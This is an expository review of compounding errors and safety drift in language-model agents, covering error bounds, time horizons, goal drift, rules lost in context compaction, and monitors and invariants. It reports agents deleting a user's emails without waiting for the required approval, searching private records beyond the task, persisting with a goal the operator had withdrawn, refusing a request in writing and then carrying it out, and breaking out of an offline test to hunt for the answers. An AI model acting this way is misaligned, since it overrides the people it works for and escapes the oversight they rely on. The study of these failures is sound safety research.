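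Drew Bagnell and Stéphane Ross showed in 2010 that the learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, a result stated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over all t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε, and also at most T.

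With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 steps in a run of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

One remedy is to let the learner act during training while the expert supplies the right action in each situation the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* proves that mistakes then grow only in proportion to T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that the benefit depends on how much loss a single wrong action causes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that loss is small and fixed, the total loss grows linearly, but if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, the bound remains quadratic even with expert corrections.

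Foster and colleagues also proved that length need not matter at all, even without such corrections. Their result requires several conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. It penalizes the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The same network acts at every step, so each step of a demonstration teaches it something about all the others.
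- The network is capable of representing the expert's behavior exactly.
- The total reward for a run stays on a fixed scale, such as pass or fail, whatever its length.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance is then independent of T. The logarithmic loss helps because it adds up over a whole demonstration, so a low total means the learner would probably reproduce the entire sequence, not just a typical step. If every step carries its own reward instead, the loss in performance grows linearly with T. For experts who act partly at random, it can still grow quadratically.

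In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the gap between learner and expert stayed the same as the horizon grew, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly. Simplified tests with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results. These findings don't cover an agent that runs longer than anything in its training, because the theorem assumes demonstrations as long as the rollout. The third condition is also doubtful for an agent facing tasks unlike its training tasks.

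Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous than when they are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies learners that output numbers, such as the forces in a robot's joints. It proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the physical system damps every disturbance and the expert's behavior is smooth and predictable. With discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the T²ε bound. A learner can choose exactly the right word most of the time, but the force it predicts is almost always slightly off.

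The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose reactions keep it stable but would destabilize the other. A learner that closely matches the demonstrations will therefore destabilize one of the two systems. In the earlier formula, L is below 1 for the system alone but above 1 for the system together with the learner. In a simulation of such a case, applying no force eventually did better than every learned policy, although it started out worse.

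The result applies only to learners whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, apart from simple random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the learner committed to several actions before looking at the state again. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem. But if the system itself amplifies disturbances, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

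The milder, polynomial results fit language-model agents more closely because these agents choose discrete tokens. Simulators of physical systems produce continuous values, so the harsher results apply to them.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier error didn't count against later turns.

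Seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did the task without being allowed to write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

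The models might have become less accurate because they cope badly with long inputs, or because seeing their own wrong answers leads them to make more. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so input length did play a part. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such loss. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers inserted more errors, even in the largest models.

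Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the right result instead of continuing the text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so they reason afresh at each turn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Today's leading agents run on thinking models, so self-conditioning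 in this simple form may affect them less. However, the running total used in the experiment is much simpler than the history of a real task.

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested agents on more realistic work: browsing the web, running operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by adding subtasks and collected more than 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, very early in web tasks and later in database and operating-system tasks. If each subtask had had the same independent chance of failure, every addition would instead have cut the success rate by the same proportion.

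Accumulated errors could cause such a drop, but so could the difficulty of coordinating more subtasks. The tested models date from 2025, so the lengths at which they failed don't predict where current agents will fail. The shape of the decline is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. It hires professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several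 times faster than humans.

METR finds h by fitting a logistic curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. If the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, is constant, then the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Here h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as p^T, but length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day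 tasks.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted human results less well. Humans succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20 percent.

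Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change during a task. The chance of success becomes 0.5^((t/h)^κ). If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans.

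The table shows what these values imply for a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 | Human value (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Task length at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | less than 1 second |

A lower κ means better results on very long tasks but worse results on short ones. The consistency across models persuaded Ord, who dropped the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. But the Weibull curve has not replaced METR's. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven. The curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20 and 80 percent but differ enormously outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve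 gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which curve is right.

The falling hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, because METR's data record whether an agent passed each task, not when it went wrong. Hamilton points out that longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The falling rate therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable the longer they run.

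A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall failure rate fall over time even if the rate for each kind of task stays constant, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose that in each hour of work agents fail half of the hard tasks still running but only 5 percent of the easy ones, and that they start with equal numbers of each. In the first hour, 27.5 percent of all attempts fail. Most of those failures are on hard tasks, so the remaining attempts are mostly on easy ones, and the overall rate falls to 20.5 percent in the second hour and 14.8 percent in the third.

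METR's own results suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the outcome depended more on the task than on chance. This also explains how Hamilton's falling hazard rate can coexist with the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues measured, since Hamilton compared results across tasks, whereas Sinha and colleagues followed single runs from turn to turn.

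### How far current agents get

Time horizons have grown very quickly. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, its top performer in March 2026, compared with about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. LeCun's formula allows such growth if errors become rarer or agents repair more of them, but the results contradict the conclusion that compounding errors limit language models to short tasks.

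The gains are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Checkable tasks may be easier to sustain over many steps partly because the agent can test its work and catch mistakes, which is rarely possible on open-ended tasks.

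The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR found a similar sensitivity in its own method. When it counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. These better results lowered the estimate because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks.

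Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, nobody can convert a time horizon into a number of steps and calculate a reliable error rate per step.

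### Failing a task and breaking a safety rule

All of these measurements concern whether an agent completes its task, but an agent breaks a safety rule if it violates the rule at any step. An agent that breaks a program and then fixes it has completed its task, while one that publishes customers' private data has broken a safety rule even if it then deletes the page. Recovery, the main reply to LeCun, does not erase a violation. A 50 percent success rate may be useful for writing software if someone checks the results, but it would be disastrous for obeying a rule against leaking data. METR doesn't report horizons even for 99 percent success, because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

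Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each step. If violations are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. This result depends heavily on independence, which none of the research above shows.

For example, suppose 99 percent of runs contain no violations, while in the other 1 percent the agent misunderstands the rule and breaks it on one step in ten on average. The average rate is still 0.1 percent per step, but only about 1 percent of 1,000-step runs contain a violation. Dependence between steps can also make long runs worse than a short test suggests. If one violation in the history makes the next more likely, as wrong sums did in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a run that goes wrong may contain many violations. If the risk instead rises with the length of the history, a rate measured over the first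 50 steps will be too low for the next 950.

Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of a violation during a rollout is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For 1,000 steps at 0.1 percent each, that sum is 100 percent, so it gives no useful limit. For the sum to stay below 1 percent over 1,000 steps, the average chance per step would have to be below 0.001 percent.

Developers can avoid relying on independence between steps by testing complete runs, since separate runs can be independent even if the steps within them aren't. About 300 runs without a violation would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such runs contain one. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. Either result would apply only to runs of the same length on similar tasks.

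With a hard constraint, such as the office agent's 500-dollar limit, the chance of violating the rule it enforces is zero at every step. The chance over the whole rollout is therefore also zero, so we don't need such an estimate for that rule.

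## Evidence on whether agents drift into unsafe behavior

Where no hard constraint enforces a rule, the risk of a long run depends on how agents come to break that rule. Researchers often call this process drift, but they use the word for quite different things. An office agent that handles purchases, bookings and staff records could do harm by any of four routes:

- Its goal fades or gives way to another. The owner asked for the cheapest suitable furniture, but after weeks of complaints from staff, the agent starts buying the most comfortable chairs.
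- It loses a rule. The owner said to ask before canceling a booking, but a later summary of the conversation leaves this out.
- Its steps are each acceptable but add up to a violation. It reads a salary file to plan a budget, saves some notes and then emails the notes to a supplier.
- It pursues a bad aim from the start. It is trying to make its spending reports look good, so it falsifies the first receipt it handles.

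Nothing drifts in the last case. A longer run only gives the agent more opportunities.

### Goals under pressure

The main measurements of whether agents drift from their goals come from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which agents traded stocks for a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The goal was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks served one goal and some the other. At each of 30 quarterly steps, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell. Over these steps, emails from staff and investors and news about rival funds pushed it towards the opposite goal, but no message contained an instruction to change goals.

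The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent puts 80 percent of its available money into stocks that serve its goal when there is no pressure, and 60 percent when there is, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, agents based on four Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal they scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so they drifted under both goals. Drift fell significantly when Arike and colleagues added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", so some of the original drift may have come from uncertainty about what the operator wanted. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test.

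*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored the agent's current holdings, so an agent that drifted could return to a score of zero. Apart from small fluctuations, every newer model stayed at zero for all 30 steps.

This robustness often failed when a newer model took over from an older one. Menon and colleagues took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes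 a similar gap, in which agents refuse a request in writing and then carry it out.

The takeover result resembles the self-conditioning found in the running-total experiment. In both, a history of wrong actions led to more of them. However, the main takeover test used a single drifted history, and a similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect varies greatly between settings. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

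An agent's history can also keep it pursuing a goal that its operator has withdrawn. In another test, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Resistance to drift is therefore not always desirable, since an operator may have good reasons to change a goal.

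An invariant can't easily keep an agent pursuing a goal such as maximizing profits, because no single purchase proves that the agent has abandoned it. But an investment fund could restrict its agent's trading tool to approved stocks. An agent that drifted couldn't then buy anything else, although it could still invest badly or leave the money idle.

### Rules that disappear from the history

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Yue's account of how she watched it "speedrun deleting" the inbox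 and ran to the computer to stop it.

Yue said the instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox but was lost when the real inbox proved large enough to trigger compaction, the condensing of the history that Codex also uses. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this cause, and Yue said that an overlooked instruction to "be proactive" might also have contributed. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete them.

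Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but didn't approve any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule remained in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing.

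*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar difference across models. Agents received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None of the seven models broke a rule when they had the full history, but after compaction they did in 30 percent of runs. A further analysis covered five of the models and included runs where an attacker tried to get the rule removed. These models never broke the rule when it survived compaction, but broke it in 38 percent of runs when it didn't.

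Most of these requests would have been harmless without the rule. When Chen gave the agents no rule, they carried out the action it forbids in 47 percent of runs. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. The agents had lost the information that an ordinary request was forbidden, but had not become careless about safety in general.

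Rule violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. An agent based on GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7 percent of runs when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summary, but in 53 percent when DeepSeek-V4 wrote it. A developer who tests only the acting model could therefore miss these violations.

Summaries can lose more constraints as a long task goes on. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no submission that merely wraps or derives from the original. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that had disappeared could rarely be recovered. Although the summary prompt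 explicitly asked for constraints to be kept, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81 percent of the users' constraints. The summaries lost 6 percent of requirements about what to build, but about 36 percent of instructions on how to work and 37 percent of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading the files it has written, but there may be no record of a prohibition outside the conversation.

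By contrast, the summaries that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested kept only 17 percent of constraints on average. Most of these summaries came from smaller open-weight models, and the researchers had inserted the constraints into long, often unrelated histories. The loss depends heavily on the model and the material, so neither figure gives a general rate for agents in use.

The loss of a rule does not explain every violation that follows it. In the programming tests, agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

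### Restoring a rule and blocking an action

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently varied whether an agent lost a rule and whether it had the opportunity to break it. The simulated tasks included sorting email, scheduling meetings and releasing software. In half of the runs, the software running the agent replaced the history with a summary that deliberately omitted the rule. Half of the runs also offered a tool that could carry out the forbidden action, so that every combination was tested. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, from 300 runs per cell.

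| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule still in the history | 0% | 9% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column were guaranteed, with or without the rule in the prompt, because a hard constraint kept the software from offering the forbidden action. The 9 percent figure shows that a visible rule was not always enough. Ying and colleagues removed the rule on purpose, so the 55 percent figure measures what can happen after a rule is lost, not how often rules are lost.

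One of the five models was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than the OpenAI models in the other compaction studies. In ten further kinds of task, it broke the rule in 62 percent of runs when the rule was missing from its context. With the rule restored, none of the five models broke it in any of 250 runs, although the forbidden action was still available and the prompt still stressed urgency. Newer models can evidently still break a rule that is lost from their context, but they can follow it reliably in some settings if it stays there.

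Several methods aim to preserve an agent's rules when software summarizes its history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to extract constraints and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of the constraints. Chen copied the rule into every compacted history and saw no violations in the main tests. Rules in the system message also survived in Chen's tests, because the software didn't summarize that message.

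*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the loss to rewriting the history, not to shortening it. Its evidence is that an agent solved as many programming problems when software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when a model summarized them. But that comparison measured problems solved, not whether constraints survived, and the placeholder method left the original instructions in place. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues rewrote nothing and kept only the five latest turns, almost none of the inserted constraints survived. The loss therefore depends on whether the shortened history still contains the rule.

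An agent's long-term memory can lose a rule's origin as well as the rule itself. For example, if a supplier writes that refunds need no approval and the memory stores the claim without its source, the agent may later treat it as company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

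Copying a rule into every prompt makes the rule's presence an invariant, but the agent can still disobey it. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A deletion tool that required a recorded approval would have prevented the deletions in all 30 sessions, because it wouldn't have depended on the agent remembering the rule.

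### Acceptable steps that add up to a violation

An agent can also follow every instruction it remembers and still leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a model to predict such leaks. They describe an agent's safety state by three properties:

- the most sensitive data it has read so far, on a five-level scale that ends with credentials such as passwords;
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, on a four-level scale from reading files to using the network;
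- whether its actions can be undone, on a three-level scale.

The first two scales can rise but never fall, like the office agent's total spending. The three scales give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states, which twelve rules sort into five levels of risk. For example, an agent that reads a confidential customer record moves from "safe" to "mild". If it then runs code, it moves to "elevated". If it then sends an email outside the company, it reaches "violated", because it has combined sensitive data, network access and an action that can't be undone.

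Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, producing 357 traces of 2 to 25 steps, with an average of 8.3. They used 285 of these traces to estimate how often the agent moved from one level to another. These estimates define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each level depends only on the current level. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning the chain can never leave it.

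| Current level | Stays at this level | Rises without a violation | Reaches a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | – | 7% |

From these numbers, Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. An agent at the critical level avoids a violation for n steps with probability 0.93ⁿ, as in the constant-error model of task failure. This probability is about 3 percent after 50 steps and approaches zero as n grows. The probability of avoiding a violation also approaches zero for agents that start at other levels, because an agent can only stay at its level, rise to a higher one or commit a violation.

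The conclusion follows from the model, but the model has no state for a finished task. Suppose an agent at the critical level has a 7 percent chance of committing a violation at each step and a 10 percent chance of finishing. The chance that it ever commits a violation is then 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10), or about 41 percent, instead of 100 percent. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally stop when they finish, and that the chance of a violation within the expected length of a task is a more useful measure.

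For an agent that does run indefinitely, the claim assumes that the risk per step stays constant. No trace was longer than 25 steps, so the data can't show whether a 7 percent risk would persist at step 100. The overall rates also combine very different tasks. The agent reached a violation in 3 percent of code-debugging traces, 4 percent of system-administration traces, 80 percent of data-handling traces and all 100 research-and-communication traces. In the combined model, an agent at the mild level is more likely to commit a violation within five steps than one at the critical level (46 percent against 30 percent), because mild states occurred disproportionately in research-and-communication tasks.

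Those violations are uncertain because the software that labeled the traces could detect which tools the agent used but not what its messages contained. An agent that read a confidential file would count as having leaked data if it then emailed a properly anonymized summary or an unrelated message. Since the communication tasks included writing to clients and preparing press releases, the rate of 100 percent may partly reflect agents doing what the user asked. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the labels may inflate the rate.

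The same labels affect the test of the monitor, which uses the Markov chain to warn of a coming violation. The monitor detected 36 of 38 violating traces, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately detected only 20 of the 38. But the monitor relies on the same description of the agent's state as the labels do, and a judge that recognized an anonymized email as harmless would have been scored as missing a violation.

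An enforcement layer could use this description to prevent leaks rather than predict them. It would track the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read and block outside messages once that level is too high. This would work for any sequence of steps, however innocent each one looked. But the rule would also have interrupted all 100 research-and-communication traces, including any in which the message was harmless.

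### Violations that start early

Many violations happen early in a task rather than building up gradually. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exceed their authority without any attacker involved. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact details, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Across 13 models, the most capable ones overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Although the title refers to drift, the most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task.

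Agents rarely had to overstep to complete the tasks. On 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Some of the least capable models overstepped less, but mainly because they did less. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 percent of runs, but it completed the task in only 27 percent.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks in which at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. The limits were also partly implicit, based on professional norms that an agent might reasonably interpret differently. An enforcement layer could block the mailbox search by limiting the agent to the records the task needs, but someone would first have to decide which records those are.

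Bad information can also cause immediate violations. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) ran simulated 23-turn investment conversations twice, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data that made risky stocks look safe. With the manipulated data, seven models recommended stocks that were too risky for the client in 65 to 93 percent of turns. A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, reports 65 to 99 percent for eight models.

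The violations began at the first turn with manipulated data and continued without correction. Wu and colleagues measured drift as the difference from the run with accurate data, not as a change over time. In 1,563 turns with manipulated data, no agent questioned the data's reliability. A standard score for recommendation quality barely changed, because it didn't measure whether a stock suited the client.

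The manipulation was deliberately extreme, and any comparison with correct risk ratings would have exposed it. But agents also made unsuitable recommendations when the researchers shifted ratings by only one level, which simple threshold checks failed to catch. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found a similar vulnerability in data-analysis agents. In tests with a GPT model, success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when tools returned corrupted results.

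A hard limit on risk would block unsuitable recommendations only if it used independent ratings. If the enforcement layer read the same manipulated data as the agent, it would approve a dangerous stock that was falsely rated safe. A payment tool has the same weakness if its stored balance doesn't match the money actually spent.

### Whether long runs fail consistently

An agent with a bad aim should fail in much the same way every time, while a confused agent should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research program run by Anthropic, measured which pattern is more common. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into two parts:

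error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error due to variance "incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half of the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

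The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among runs on the same programming task, those with more actions than the median were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar to those of shorter runs.

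Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence for this is indirect. They observed the length of runs instead of controlling it, so confusion may have made runs longer, rather than longer runs causing confusion. They also measured incoherence as a share of error, which can rise while the total number of errors falls. Because they compared separate runs, they didn't measure whether an agent's aim changed within a run. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

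*AgentDrift* shows that agents can also fail very consistently over long runs. Its investment advisers made the same kind of mistake turn after turn because they received the same kind of false information each time. Looking for differences between repeated runs would not expose such an error.

A hard constraint blocks a forbidden action whether the agent proposes it by accident or on purpose. The difference matters for actions the constraint doesn't cover, because a confused agent may stumble on an unguarded route, but an agent with a consistent aim can search for one. *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) reports that OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, searched for such a route during a security test that was supposed to run without direct internet access. They got online through a flaw in a server for software packages and looked for the test's answers.

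## Which safety requirements can be written as invariants

The hard constraints described so far limit payments, deletions and trades, which software can count or block. But owners also want agents to finish their work, keep secrets and be honest. Whether an invariant can guarantee a requirement depends largely on the requirement's logical form. Computer scientists worked out most of this theory for ordinary programs decades before anyone built agents from language models.

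### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property, such as the office agent's spending limit, only rules out something bad, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by considering how an unfinished run could continue:

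- If a run violates a safety property, it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- For a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

"The agent never emails a customer's file to an outsider" is a safety property, because once the agent has sent the file, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is a liveness property. No finite trace can prove that the agent violated it, because the answer could still come at the next step.

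The two kinds also need different proofs. Programmers prove safety properties with invariants, but to prove a liveness property they need a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of unanswered customers. Code outside the model can block a bad answer, but it can't make the model produce a good one, so it can't ensure that this number falls.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (2026), an agent helping a company's security team must have an incident ticket at every step, and must resolve the ticket or escalate it to specialists before finishing. *CaMeLoT* classes this policy as a liveness property, but software could enforce much of it by refusing to let the agent finish until it has resolved or escalated the ticket. The software could not ensure that the agent ever does either, because the agent might work on the ticket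 forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs can be split this way into a safety property and a liveness property.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before a violation. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons. A monitor observes only one run, so the requirement must apply to each run separately. It has no information about later steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step might have repaired it. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it never rejects the run.

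One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and block any messages after that. In another example, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but can't guarantee that the customer is served, because the seller can stop.

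A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. If an agent must answer each customer within an hour, a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is 20 steps, a monitor can prevent a violation by halting the agent before step 21, although the customer still gets no answer.

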